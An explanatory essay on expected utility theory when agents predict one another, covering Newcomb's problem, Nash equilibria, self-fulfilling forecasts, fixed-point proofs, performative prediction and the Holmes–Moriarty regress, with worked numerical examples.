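# Expected utility theory when agents predict one another

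## What does expected utility theory assume about the world?

Expected utility theory is the standard account of rational choice under uncertainty in economics, statistics and philosophy. An agent lists her possible acts and the possible states of the world, assigns a value to each outcome and a probability to each state, and picks the act with the highest probability-weighted average value. This method works well for weather, dice and lottery tickets, which are unaffected by anyone's deliberation. In a *reflexive environment*, however, the state of the world depends on what an agent in it believes or predicts, or on what others predict she will do. Much of the world is like this. Investors trade on forecasts of prices, and a poker player bets partly on what she thinks her opponent expects of her. In such environments, the method can give conflicting recommendations or none at all.

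The statistician Leonard Savage gave the theory the form in which most people now learn it. *Foundations of Statistics* (Savage 1972, first published in 1954) introduces the theory's parts with the example of a cook making an omelet. The cook finds five good eggs already broken into a bowl and a sixth, unbroken, beside it. He must use the sixth egg now or waste it.

| Act | The egg is good | The egg is rotten |
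|---|---|---|
| Break it into the bowl | six-egg omelet (6) | no omelet, five good eggs destroyed (0) |
| Break it into a saucer | six-egg omelet, a saucer to wash (5) | five-egg omelet, a saucer to wash (4) |
| Throw it away | five-egg omelet, a good egg wasted (4) | five-egg omelet (5) |

The rows are acts and the columns are *states*, descriptions of the world that leave out nothing relevant. Each cell holds an outcome (Savage's word is "consequence"). The numbers in brackets are utilities, which measure how much the cook wants each outcome; Savage gave none, and these are only for illustration. The cook also needs a credence, a subjective probability, for each state. The expected utility of an act A is then

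EU(A) = Cr(S₁) × U(A & S₁) + … + Cr(Sₙ) × U(A & Sₙ)

where Cr stands for credence, U for utility, and S₁ to Sₙ for the states. If the cook is 90% confident that the egg is good, the bowl scores 5.4, the saucer 4.9 and the bin 4.1. At 70% the saucer wins, with 4.7 against 4.2 for the bowl and 4.3 for the bin. The two ways of breaking the egg change places at 80%.

### Two theorems, and where independence comes in

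Why multiply and add, and not, say, avoid the worst case? In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern offered an answer. They began, as HET Website's *The von Neumann-Morgenstern Expected Utility Theory* explains, with an agent's preferences over lotteries, where a lottery is a list of outcomes with their probabilities. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* lists five axioms for such preferences:

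- Completeness: the agent can compare any two lotteries.
- Transitivity: if she prefers A to B and B to C, she prefers A to C.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in her preferences, some gamble on A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportion, does not reverse her preference between them.
- Reduction: a lottery whose prizes are lotteries is worth the same as the simple lottery with the same overall probabilities.

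An agent satisfies all five axioms exactly when utilities can be assigned to outcomes so that she prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. The axioms allow her acts to affect the world, since two acts can be two lotteries with different odds. But the theorem assumes she already has the odds for each lottery. It doesn't help her work out which lottery an act amounts to, and that is often the hard part in a reflexive environment.

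Savage's theorem is more ambitious, because it derives the probabilities too. Gaifman and Liu (2015), in *Context-Dependent Utilities*, set out its four ingredients: a set of states, a set of consequences, a set of acts, and the agent's preferences among the acts. If the preferences satisfy Savage's postulates, there is exactly one probability measure p over the states, and a utility function u over consequences (unique once one picks a zero and a unit), such that the agent weakly prefers act f to act g exactly when

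Σ p(s) × u(f(s)) ≥ Σ p(s) × u(g(s)),

with the sums running over the states s. (This is the version for finitely many states. Savage's own proof needs infinitely many.)

Expected utility theory assumes that which state of the world obtains does not depend on which act the agent chooses. This assumption, called *act-state independence*, is built into the notation. Savage defines an act as "a function attaching a consequence to each state of the world", so the states are specified before any act is applied to them. When the theory compares two acts, it uses the same probability p(s) for each state s under both. The assumption is harmless in Savage's omelet example, because the egg is already good or rotten before the cook decides what to do with it.

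Ignoring the assumption leads to bad advice, as an example in *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* shows. A student deciding whether to study takes "I will pass" and "I won't pass" as her states, even though studying changes her chances of passing. She reasons that in either state she would give up an evening's fun for nothing by studying, so she doesn't study. In the textbook's example, she has a 90% chance of passing if she studies and a 20% chance if she doesn't. The utilities are 1 for studying and passing, −8 for studying and failing, 5 for passing without studying, and −2 for failing without studying. Weighting the utilities for each choice by the probabilities given that choice yields an expected utility of 0.1 for studying and −0.6 for not studying.

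Savage handled cases like this by adding states until each one settled the question, as he recommended to a cook unsure whether one rotten egg spoils a whole omelet. If studying never hurts the student's chances, her new states are "I pass whether or not I study" (20%), "I pass only if I study" (70%) and "I fail either way" (10%). Studying does not affect which of these is true, and the sums are still 0.1 and −0.6. In 1981, the philosopher David Lewis built a general theory on such states. He called them dependency hypotheses, each of which specifies completely how the things an agent cares about do and do not depend causally on what she does now.

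So ordinary cause and effect is no great threat to Savage's framework. Prediction is harder to absorb.

### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the best-known example, and the philosopher Robert Nozick brought it to a wide audience. In *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice*, Nozick (1969) describes a being with an excellent record of predicting people's choices. An agent may take an opaque box alone, or take both it and a transparent box that holds $1,000. The being has already predicted her choice. If it predicted that she would take only the opaque box, it put $1,000,000 inside, and if it predicted that she would take both, it left the opaque box empty. The agent knows all of this when she chooses.

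| Act | Predicted: one box | Predicted: two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* distinguishes three senses in which states can be independent of acts. In Newcomb's problem, the states are logically independent of the acts, since every combination of the two is possible. They are also causally independent, because the money is already either in the box or not when she chooses. But they are not probabilistically independent, because her taking one box is strong evidence that the being predicted it. Lewis's repair does not remove this last dependence, because "The million is there whichever I take" is already a dependency hypothesis, and it is far more probable given that she takes one box than given that she takes both.

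Decision theorists therefore work with two formulas. *Causal expected utility* uses states that the act cannot influence, with their plain credences:

EU_c(A) = Σ Cr(Sᵢ) × U(A & Sᵢ)

*Evidential expected utility* replaces each credence with the credence conditional on the act, Cr(Sᵢ | A), which is Cr(Sᵢ & A) divided by Cr(A):

EU_e(A) = Σ Cr(Sᵢ | A) × U(A & Sᵢ)

Let utility equal dollars and let the being be right 99% of the time, whichever choice people make. The evidential values are

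one box: 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = 990,000

two boxes: 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000

For the causal values, let c be the agent's credence, whatever it is, that the million is in the box:

one box: c × 1,000,000

two boxes: c × 1,001,000 + (1 − c) × 1,000 = c × 1,000,000 + 1,000

Taking two boxes is worth exactly 1,000 more than taking one at every value of c. The gap between the evidential values is very large, but a disagreement doesn't require a near-perfect predictor. With these prizes, the evidential formula gives taking one box the higher value once the being's accuracy passes 50.05%.

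Philosophers have disagreed about Newcomb's problem for more than fifty years. One-boxers argue that the aim is to get money, and nearly everyone who takes one box leaves with a million dollars, while nearly everyone who takes both leaves with a thousand. Two-boxers reply that a friend who could see inside the opaque box would advise taking both whatever she saw, and that it is odd to reject advice one knows an informed friend would give. They also argue that taking one box is not what makes one-boxers rich, just as buying a business-class ticket does not make someone rich, even though people who fly business class are richer than people who fly economy.

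The problem can also arise without a mysterious being. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* points out that two people who think alike pose it for each other in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The similarity in their thinking takes the place of a prediction. In this game, each of two separated suspects does better by confessing whatever the other does, but both do better if both keep silent than if both confess. Suppose each gets five years in prison if both confess and one year if neither does, while a lone confessor goes free and the silent partner gets eight years. If a suspect is 80% confident that her partner will choose as she does, silence has an evidential value of −2.4 and confession has one of −4. The causal formula ranks confession higher however confident she is.

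### When the state is another player's choice

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, one act is better in every column, so a causal reasoner need not ask what the other suspect will do. Most games have no such act. In matching pennies, as Hammond's *Mixed Strategies* describes it, two players each put a penny on a table at the same moment. Player 1 takes both coins if the faces match, and player 2 takes them if they differ. The table lists player 1's winnings first, then player 2's.

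| | Player 2: heads | Player 2: tails |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1: heads | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| Player 1: tails | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

Suppose player 1 treats player 2's choice as a state and assigns it a credence (some theorists dispute this step). If her credence that he will show heads is q, showing heads is worth 2q − 1 to her and showing tails is worth 1 − 2q. Her *best response* is the act with the highest expected utility given what she believes he will do, so it is heads whenever q is above one half. But player 2 can reason about her in the same way, and he wants the coins to differ while she wants them to match. In every cell of the table, one player would rather have shown the other face.

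Game theorists solve this problem by letting the players randomise. A player using a *mixed strategy* chooses an act with a chance device that has fixed probabilities, such as a coin toss. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one per player, in which each is a best response to the others. In matching pennies, the only Nash equilibrium is for both players to show heads with probability one half. Against an opponent who does that, heads, tails and any mixture of the two all have an expected utility of zero, so neither player gains by changing strategy.

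Nash (1951) proved in *Non-Cooperative Games* that every game with finitely many players and acts has at least one such equilibrium. His proof defines a rule that takes any set of mixed strategies and shifts each player's probabilities towards the acts that would have given her a higher expected utility than her current mixture. The rule leaves a set of strategies unchanged exactly when no player can gain by changing her own strategy, so its *fixed points* (values that a function returns unchanged) are the equilibria. A theorem by the mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer guarantees that a continuous rule of this kind has a fixed point.

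Nash proved that a mutually stable set of strategies exists, but not that rational players will find it. In matching pennies, a player who expects her opponent to toss a coin is indifferent between all her options, so expected utility gives her no reason to prefer tossing one herself. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* argues that even when a game has only one equilibrium, common knowledge of the payoffs and of everyone's rationality does not ensure that the players play it. They also seem to need to be able to replicate each other's deliberation, or at least its end point.

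### What it means for the theory to fail

People who say that expected utility theory "fails" when agents predict one another may mean quite different things, some much worse for the theory than others.

The mildest complaint is that the case does not satisfy the premises of a representation theorem, a result like Savage's that derives probabilities and utilities from preferences. Baccelli (2021), in *Expected Utility in 3D*, gives the example of a manager whose effort changes the probability of each level of profit, which economists call moral hazard. If her probabilities vary from act to act while her utilities stay the same, her preferences violate Savage's axioms. The same complaint applies to Newcomb's problem for anyone who thinks that probabilistic dependence matters. A causal decision theorist will answer that the contents of the box are a state like any other and that the axioms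 apply unchanged.

Such a failure shouldn't be given too much weight. Savage's premises are strained even in an everyday case like making an omelet. Gaifman and Liu point out that his derivation of utilities tacitly assumes that every consequence has an act that yields it in every state, including an act that yields a six-egg omelet when the sixth egg is rotten. Expected utility theory also has foundations other than Savage's. Richard Jeffrey proved a representation theorem for the evidential formula, Brad Armendt proved one for the causal formula, and James Joyce later proved a general theorem that yields either. We also can't always tell from an agent's choices whether the independence assumption holds. Baccelli shows that preferences that obey all of Savage's axioms also fit infinitely many descriptions in which both probability and utility vary with the act, in ways that cancel out.

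A more serious failure occurs when no act is best given the beliefs that the agent would hold on choosing it. Suppose player 2 in matching pennies, who wants the coins to differ, faces an opponent who predicts him correctly 90% of the time. If he settles on heads, he should be 90% confident that she is showing heads too. Heads is then worth −0.8 to him and tails 0.8, so he should switch. If he settles on tails, the same calculation favors heads. Philosophers call such decisions unstable because whichever act he settles on, the causal formula then ranks the other higher. The evidential formula gives both acts −0.8, so it ranks neither above the other. Tossing a coin to decide helps him only if his opponent cannot predict the toss. Newcomb's problem does not have this instability. An agent who settles on two boxes becomes 99% sure that the opaque one is empty, and by her new credences two boxes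 are still worth more, at 11,000 compared with 10,000 for one box.

In the worst case, an agent cannot begin to calculate expected utility because she has no consistent or computable belief about her environment. Suppose that both players in matching pennies foresee each other's choice with certainty, and that each chooses a best response. No pair of choices meets both conditions, because in every pair one player would do better by switching. The players therefore cannot have credences that satisfy both conditions.

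Computation sets another kind of limit. Savage admitted that no one could plan a whole life, or even play a game of chess, by surveying every policy against every state, and he advised people to work with small, simplified worlds. A bigger computer might help with that problem, but it would not remove the one described in *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019). An agent that is part of its environment is smaller than the environment, so it cannot hold a complete and accurate model of it. *Embedded Agency* contrasts this with AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealised agent, which assigns a probability to every environment that a computer program could generate and maximises expected reward over all of them. No program can compute what AIXI does, so an environment that contains a second AIXI is generally not among those to which the first assigns any probability.

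## Can a forecast be correct if people act on it?

An agent can face this problem even when the other agents are simpler than she is. If she publishes a forecast and people believe it, the forecast becomes one of the causes of the event it predicts. A forecast that was correct while she kept it private may therefore be wrong once people have responded to it.

A forecast can come true because people act on it. The sociologist Robert Merton named this half of the problem in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948), and illustrated it with a parable about a bank. In 1932 the Last National Bank is sound, but a rumor spreads that it is insolvent, and depositors queue to withdraw their money. The queue alarms more depositors, and within two days the bank has failed. Merton contrasts the bank with Halley's comet, whose orbit does not depend on what astronomers predict.

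Merton defines a self-fulfilling prophecy as one that starts from "a false definition of the situation" and leads people to act in ways that make it true. In his example of a bank ruined by a rumor, the rumor is false at first, because the bank would have survived for years if nobody had believed it. Those who spread the rumor can then point to the ruined bank as proof that they were right. Merton's main concern was racial prejudice. White trade unionists in the United States kept Black workers out of their unions, saying that they were strikebreakers. Shut out of many jobs, thousands of Black workers then took the work that employers offered them during strikes. As evidence that the exclusion came first, Merton notes that Black strikebreaking virtually disappeared in industries where unions had begun to admit Black members.

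A self-defeating prediction, which Merton called a "suicidal prophecy", would have come true if people had not reacted to it. The philosopher Roger Buck discussed the standard example in 1963. An economist predicts a glut of wheat and a fall in its price. Farmers believe him and use their land for something else, so the glut never comes, and the price may even rise a little.

Philosophers have disagreed about what makes a prediction reflexive. Matthew Kopec (2011) called a prediction reflexive if the way its author spreads it helps cause it to come out true or false. He also defended a weaker version, in which spreading the prediction need only change the probability of the predicted event. Harel (2026), in *Self-defeating and self-fulfilling reactivity*, objects that such definitions are too broad. Suppose a scholar predicts how many papers the open journals in his field will publish next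 year, and publishes his prediction in one of them. His paper adds one to the count, which could make the prediction true or false even if nobody reads it.

Harel wants belief and action to do the work. On his definition, a theory is self-defeating, relative to two of its predictions and a group of agents, when four conditions hold:

- An earlier prediction from the theory came true, and a later prediction of the same quantity did not.
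- The agents believed the later prediction.
- Their belief explains how they reacted.
- Their reaction was enough to make the later prediction false.

For a self-fulfilling theory, "true" and "false" are swapped. Harel compares two periods, whereas Buck compared the actual world with one in which the prediction had stayed private. Harel argues that scientists can check his version against their records. This is less of an advantage than it seems, because although an earlier success shows that the theory once worked, the fourth condition is still a causal claim about the later period, which is hard to assess without some view of what the farmers would otherwise have planted.

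The definition shows that Merton was wrong to say that predictions can affect their own outcomes only in human affairs. Astronomers' predictions couldn't affect his comet because nobody could change its orbit. But if physicists predict that an asteroid will hit Earth in 100 days, and an engineer who believes them invents a way to stop it, their prediction causes its own failure. Harel adds the real case of the snow leopard, which many scientists once expected to die out soon. Governments and conservation groups acted on the warning, and by 2017 the species was no longer on the endangered list.

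### The fixed-point argument

The economist in the wheat example could have allowed for the farmers' reaction and announced a different price. But the farmers would have reacted to that announcement too, so one might suspect that any price he announced would turn out to be wrong. Some economists, including Oskar Morgenstern, doubted for reasons like this that economic forecasting was possible at all.

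Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, proved that under certain conditions the chase has an end. In the same year Herbert Simon gave a similar proof for election forecasts. The proofs set aside the ordinary difficulties of prediction by assuming that the forecaster could get the answer right in private, and ask only what difference publication makes. Let P be the published forecast of some quantity, such as a price, and let R(P) be the value that the quantity takes once people have reacted to P. The forecast is correct when

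R(P) = P

so a correct published forecast is a fixed point of the reaction. Harel separates three conditions that together guarantee one. The quantity must lie between two finite bounds, k and K. R must have a definite value for every forecast between them. And R must be continuous, which means that the outcome never jumps when the forecast changes slightly.

A short argument shows why these conditions suffice for a single quantity. If the forecaster announces the lowest possible value, k, the outcome R(k) cannot be lower, so R(k) − k is zero or positive. If she announces the highest possible value, K, the outcome R(K) cannot be higher, so R(K) − K is zero or negative. The difference changes continuously as the forecast moves from k to K, so it is zero for some forecast, and that forecast is correct. For several quantities, the proof needs Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which also guarantees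 that Nash equilibria exist.

Take an election in which a candidate's supporters are less likely to vote the safer she looks. Suppose that a published forecast p of her share of the vote leads to the share

v(p) = 0.60 − 0.4 × (p − 0.5)

With no forecast, people expect a close race, as if p were 0.5, and the candidate gets 60%. If a pollster predicts this and publishes 60%, the forecast will be wrong, because some of the candidate's supporters relax and she gets 56%. Publishing 56% would also be wrong, because she would then get 57.6%. The forecast that remains correct after everyone has read it is the solution of p = 0.8 − 0.4p, which is 0.8/1.4, or about 57.1%.

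The proof shows that such a number exists, but Palacio-Vera (2023) points out in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* that finding it requires knowing people's whole reaction, including how much they will believe the forecaster, and that the correct forecast differs with each degree of belief. If only half of the voters in the example pay attention to polls, 0.4 becomes 0.2 and the correct forecast is 58.3%. If the pollster overestimates her influence and publishes 57.1%, the candidate will get 58.6%.

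There can also be more than one correct forecast, depending largely on whether people want to do the same as everyone else or the opposite. Palacio-Vera calls the first kind of people trackers and the second hermits. Depositors in a bank run are trackers, and drivers avoiding a traffic jam are hermits. In his model, people revise their expectations after each mistake. When the group contains enough hermits, a correct public forecast is possible whenever a correct private one is, even if the forecaster does not know how many people believe her. When everyone is a tracker and fully believes the forecast, a correct public forecast is possible even where a correct private one is not. "The bank will fail" and "the bank will survive" could each come true if all the depositors believed it, so a forecaster with enough credibility in effect chooses between them.

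### Where the proof stops

Critics of the 1954 proofs accept the mathematics but dispute the conditions, especially the condition that the outcome varies continuously with the forecast. Suppose the candidate's supporters ignore the polls until a forecast reaches 55%, when many decide she is safe and stay at home. She gets 58% of the vote after any forecast below 55%, and 52% after any forecast of 55% or more. No forecast is correct, because the outcome jumps from above the forecast to below it without equalling it.

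Such jumps are common. The sociologist Richard Henshel noted that retailers charge $39.99 rather than $40, presumably because demand drops sharply at the round number. Other critics noted that newspapers and readers round off poll results, so the public may react to 42% and 43% but to nothing in between. But if raising the forecast never lowers the outcome, as when confidence in a bank helps it survive, a theorem of the logician Alfred Tarski implies that a fixed point exists however much the reaction jumps. Jumps can rule out a correct forecast only where raising the forecast sometimes lowers the outcome, as in the election.

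Karl Egil Aubert, a mathematician, raised a more basic objection in 1982, that votes are not a continuous quantity. Harel illustrates it with a mayoral election in a town of ten voters, where a candidate's share can only be a multiple of 10%. The objection can be decisive in a town that small. Suppose a candidate would get six votes if the forecast gave her 50%, and one fewer for each 10 points added to the forecast. She would then get five votes if the forecast gave her 60%, and no other multiple of 10% would come true. The fixed point is 55%, which would require five and a half votes.

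However, in a city of a million voters who react in the same way, 550,000 votes is a possible result, and a forecast of 55% comes true. More generally, if voters' reactions are smooth except that votes come in whole numbers, a forecaster in a large electorate can always get within a vote or two of the result. Aubert was right that the proof does not strictly apply to elections, but his point makes little difference to real polls unless voters' reactions also change abruptly as the forecast changes.

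Harel describes two further ways for the proof to fail. One is that the value of R may be impossible to know in advance. When people respond to a forecast with a new invention, as the engineer did with the asteroid, nobody could have accounted for that response in the forecast without already having the invention. He concedes that inventions upset private predictions too, though a frightening forecast can prompt inventions that nobody would otherwise have attempted.

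People may also want to prove the forecaster wrong. Grunberg and Modigliani compared this case to a game of matching pennies in which one player has to show her coin first, and they thought it had little practical importance. Harel disagrees. He suggests that firms selling under a price cap may deliberately produce less than the official who set the cap predicted, to discredit him and get the cap raised. That could explain some of the shortages that often follow price controls. But economists have other explanations for them, and firms that behaved like this would take care to hide it.

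These failures all depend on something awkward in the way people react, but Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found one that does not. In a general model of exchange under uncertainty, there may be no statistically correct public prediction, even for otherwise well-behaved economies, unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data. This seriously limits the 1954 result, because it applies to economic forecasting, which Grunberg and Modigliani set out to defend, and forecasters normally want to use all the data they can get.

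### Forecasting what would happen under each policy

Forecasts of epidemics can fail for the same reason as the poll with a threshold. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives a simplified example. Let F be the published probability that there will be many cases of Covid-19. The government orders social distancing if F is above one half, and otherwise does nothing. Assume that there will be many cases if and only if the government does not order distancing.

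If F is above one half, the government acts and there are few cases, so the true probability of many cases is 0. If F is one half or less, the government does nothing and the true probability is 1. No value of F matches the probability it brings about.

The solution is to publish the probability of many cases under each policy, which is 1 without distancing and 0 with it. The government compares the two and orders distancing. Publication changes what happens but not what would happen under either policy, so both probabilities remain correct. Climate scientists do this when they predict global temperatures for several scenarios of future pollution.

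A forecaster who gives a single forecast of the epidemic repeats the mistake of the student who treated "I will pass" as a state of the world. The forecast assigns one probability to an outcome that depends on a decision the government has not yet made. The pair of conditional forecasts gives the government a probability for the outcome under each act, which it needs to calculate expected utility.

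Boeken and colleagues prove that if we know only which variables influence which, a correct conditional forecast is guaranteed only when the policy screens off the outcome from the forecast, meaning that someone who knows the policy would learn nothing more about the outcome from the forecast. This holds, for example, if the forecast affects the outcome only through the policy and no hidden factor affects both policy and outcome. The condition could fail if the forecast for "no distancing" is so alarming that people stay home voluntarily, because publishing it then changes what would happen under that policy. The forecaster can also make her forecast conditional on citizens' behavior, but each added condition leaves her readers knowing less about what will actually happen.

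### Models that retrain on their own effects

When a bank uses a statistical model to decide on loans, the model's forecasts can change how customers behave. If the model gives a customer a high risk of default, the bank may charge her more interest, which makes default more likely. Other customers may change their payment habits to lower their predicted risk. The bank later refits the model to data that these forecasts helped to produce. Juan Perdomo and three colleagues introduced a framework for such cases in *Performative Prediction* (2020), which gave the field its name. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste et al., 2026) uses the bank as a running example.

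The framework describes a model by its parameters, θ. A *distribution map* D takes each θ to D(θ), the distribution of the data that appear once that model is in use. A loss function ℓ(z; θ) measures how badly model θ does on a data point z. The expected loss of one model, θ, on the data that another model, θ′, gives rise to is

Risk(θ, D(θ′)) = the average of ℓ(z; θ) when z comes from D(θ′)

A model is *performatively stable* if no other model has a lower risk on the data that the stable model itself produces. It is *performatively optimal* if its risk on its own data is at least as low as every other model's risk on that other model's own data:

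θ_stable minimises Risk(θ, D(θ_stable))

θ_optimal minimises Risk(θ, D(θ))

The test for stability varies the model but holds the data fixed, which amounts to assuming act-state independence, while the test for optimality lets the data change with the model. Kehrenberg and colleagues explain that neither property implies the other in general. Stability is much easier to check, because the bank needs only the data it already has. To check optimality, it would have to know how its customers would respond to every other model.

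Stable models are the fixed points of *retraining*, in which the bank repeatedly replaces its model with the one that does best on the latest data. The 2020 paper gave a condition under which retraining converges, which Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, restate with three constants:

- γ is a lower limit on how sharply the loss curves upward as θ changes. A large γ keeps the best model from moving far when the data change.
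- β is an upper limit on how fast the slope of the loss can change.
- ε measures the strength of the reaction. Moving the parameters by a distance d shifts the distribution of the data by at most ε × d.

If εβ/γ is less than 1, retraining converges to a unique stable model, and it does so quickly.

In the smooth version of the election poll, the model is the single number p and the loss is the squared error, so β and γ both equal 2. The strength of the voters' reaction, ε, is 0.4, so εβ/γ is also 0.4. A pollster who always publishes the previous result as her next forecast goes from 60% to 56%, then 57.6%, then 57.0%, and each error is 0.4 times the size of the one before. If voters react more strongly and ε is 1.5, a correct forecast still exists, at 54%, but the same pollster goes from 60% to 45% and then to 67.5%, moving further from it each time.

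When the reaction jumps, there may be no stable model. Farina and Perdomo give the example of public schools that offer extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating is below a cutoff, which makes actual graduation rates jump at the cutoff. The reaction to the epidemic forecast also jumps, so a forecaster who retrains on each outcome publishes 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on forever. Other researchers showed in 2026 that even without jumps, finding a single stable model can be about as hard as computing a Nash equilibrium once εβ/γ is above 1. Nobody knows a fast method for computing a Nash equilibrium.

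Farina and Perdomo avoid both problems by letting the forecaster pick at random from several models. They use the idea of *regret*. After T rounds, a forecaster's regret is her total loss minus the total loss of the best single model in hindsight:

Regret = Σ ℓ(zₜ; θₜ) − min over θ of Σ ℓ(zₜ; θ)

Over T rounds, a *no-regret* algorithm keeps total regret growing more slowly than T, whatever the data. The theorem concerns a forecaster who runs such an algorithm and then picks one of the T resulting models at random, each with equal probability. On the data that this mixture produces, no single model's expected loss is lower than the mixture's by more than Regret/T, which shrinks towards zero as T grows.

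The theorem assumes that the loss is bounded and that the algorithm is deterministic, so that past data fully determine the next model. It needs no assumptions about how people react, because a no-regret algorithm's guarantee holds even against an adversary who sees each model before choosing the data to test it on, and people reacting to a forecast are no harder a case. Common methods qualify, including gradient descent, which adjusts a model in small steps to reduce its loss. Its margin shrinks in proportion to 1/√T if the loss is convex and has a bounded slope, and the parameters stay within a bounded region.

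This is much weaker than a correct forecast, as the epidemic example shows. Suppose the forecaster fits each new forecast to all past outcomes, not just the latest. Starting from 0, she publishes 0, 1, 1/2, 2/3, 1/2, 3/5 and so on, approaching 1/2, while the epidemic comes every other time. Over the long run, no constant forecast would have had a noticeably lower average squared error on those outcomes. Yet anyone who knew the government's rule could tell from each published number whether the epidemic would come. The mixture counts as stable only because it is compared with constant forecasts and the outcomes are held fixed.

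### Why a correct forecast can be a bad one

For anyone who cares about the outcome, a forecast's accuracy is at most one consideration among several. The worst thing about the Last National Bank rumor was that it came true. Schools that identify students at risk of dropping out hope their forecasts will turn out to be wrong.

Suppose a regulator publishes a probability θ that a bank will survive the year, and the depositors' reaction makes the true probability 0.1 + 0.8θ. These numbers are illustrative. The loss is again the squared error, with survival counted as 1 and failure as 0.

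| Published chance of survival | True chance of survival | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 0.10 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.25 |
| 90% | 82% | 0.15 |
| 100% | 90% | 0.10 |

The only correct forecast is 50%. Retraining leads to it from any starting point, so a regulator who begins at 90% will next publish 82%, then 75.6%, and so on toward 50%. But 50% also has the largest expected error of any forecast, because it makes the bank's fate as uncertain as possible. Farina and Perdomo note that earlier work had found cases like this, in which the stable solution has the highest risk.

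Forecasts of 0% and 100% tie for the smallest expected squared error, but neither is correct. The bank usually fails after a forecast of 0% and usually survives after a forecast of 100%, so a regulator who wants it to survive would do best to publish 100% while privately believing 90%. Because publishing a forecast can affect the outcome, the forecast with the highest expected utility may not be the one the forecaster believes.

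Conditional forecasts do not remove the conflict. Boeken and colleagues show this with an example adapted from earlier work. A decision maker has two options, the first of which succeeds half the time and the second a quarter of the time. She takes whichever option her forecaster rates higher, then penalizes him by the squared difference between the probability he stated for that option and the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure). If he is honest, she takes the first option and his expected penalty is 0.25. If he says that the first option succeeds only 20% of the time and tells the truth about the second, she takes the second. His expected penalty falls to about 0.19, because an outcome with a 25% chance is easier to predict than a coin toss. Her chance of success halves, and because she never tries the first option, she gets no evidence that his forecast for it was false.

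Boeken and colleagues show that a decision-maker can remove a forecaster's motive for misleading her by paying him according to how well things turn out for her. If she adds a small enough bonus for accuracy, he also does best by telling the truth about the option she takes. The scheme works only if the forecast affects the outcome solely through her choice, and she has to know a minimum difference in expected utility between her options to set the bonus. Even then, his forecasts for the options she turns down may be wrong, because she can't test them.

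## Why does modelling someone who is modelling you lead to a regress?

A farmer can read a forecast of the wheat price and decide what to plant without asking what the forecaster expects him to do. Two people trying to predict each other have a harder problem, because each needs to know what the other has concluded before reaching their own conclusion.

The economist Oskar Morgenstern illustrated this regress with a Sherlock Holmes story, in a 1928 book on economic forecasting and again in a 1935 article. Holmes is leaving London by train for Dover, where he can escape to the Continent. His enemy, Professor Moriarty, sees him go and follows in a faster special train. Holmes's train stops once, at Canterbury, and each man has to choose where to get off. If they choose the same station, Moriarty will kill Holmes.

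Holmes expects Moriarty to hurry to Dover, so he plans to get off at Canterbury. But Moriarty may foresee this and stop at Canterbury himself. If Holmes foresees that, he should stay on to Dover. If Moriarty foresees that too, he should go to Dover, as Holmes first expected, and the same reasoning starts again.

*Correct Foresight, Perfect Foresight, and Intertemporal Equilibrium* (Glasner, 2017) quotes the 1935 passage in which Morgenstern concluded that no amount of knowledge can end the chain. Only an arbitrary decision can, he argued, and the other man would have to foresee that decision as well. Morgenstern was criticizing the economic theory of his day, which described an equilibrium over time by assuming that everyone foresees future prices. Those prices depend on what other people do, which depends on what they foresee. He thought that adding more people made the problem worse, and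 that unlimited foresight and economic equilibrium were therefore incompatible.

Friedrich Hayek published what was probably a reply to Morgenstern in 1937. As Glasner explains it, Hayek treated correct foresight as part of the definition of equilibrium. People are in equilibrium over time when their plans fit together, which requires their expectations of one another to be correct. An economist who describes such a state does not claim that people have superhuman foresight, or that foresight brought the equilibrium about. If Holmes and Moriarty choose only once and cannot randomise, their situation has no equilibrium, so they cannot both have correct foresight. Hayek's definition answers Morgenstern's attack on the concept of equilibrium, but it doesn't explain how people who start without correct expectations could come to have them.

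Morgenstern also generalised too quickly from an unusual case, since Holmes and Moriarty, like the players in matching pennies, have no consistent pair of choices. Two friends on separate trains who want to meet at either station can also wonder forever what the other expects, but "both go to Dover" and "both go to Canterbury" are each consistent. The friends only lack a reason to pick one. Markets can have consistent outcomes too. Under the conditions that Grunberg and Modigliani later identified, at least one forecast of a price is still correct after people react to it.

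### How Holmes can stop guessing

In *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), Morgenstern and John von Neumann solved the chase by letting both men randomise. Scientific American's *The Game Theory Hidden in the Mind of Sherlock Holmes* sets out the payoffs that Morgenstern and von Neumann chose. The table lists Moriarty's payoffs, and Holmes's are the same numbers with the opposite sign.

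| | Holmes: Dover | Holmes: Canterbury |
|---|---|---|
| Moriarty: Dover | 100 | 0 |
| Moriarty: Canterbury | −50 | 100 |

Moriarty gets 100 whenever he catches Holmes. He loses 50 if Holmes reaches the Continent, and he gets 0 if Holmes gets off at Canterbury alone, because Holmes is then alive but still in England.

Let p be the probability that Holmes goes to Dover. His expected payoff is

if Moriarty goes to Dover: −100p

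if Moriarty stops at Canterbury: 50p − 100(1 − p) = 150p − 100

Von Neumann advised making the worse of these two numbers as high as possible. As p rises, one falls and the other rises, so the worse one is highest when they are equal, at p = 2/5. Holmes then expects −40 wherever Moriarty goes. By the same reasoning, Moriarty should go to Dover with probability 3/5, which gives him an expected 40 whatever Holmes does. The two men meet at Dover with probability 2/5 × 3/5 and at Canterbury with probability 3/5 × 2/5, so Moriarty catches Holmes 48% of the time.

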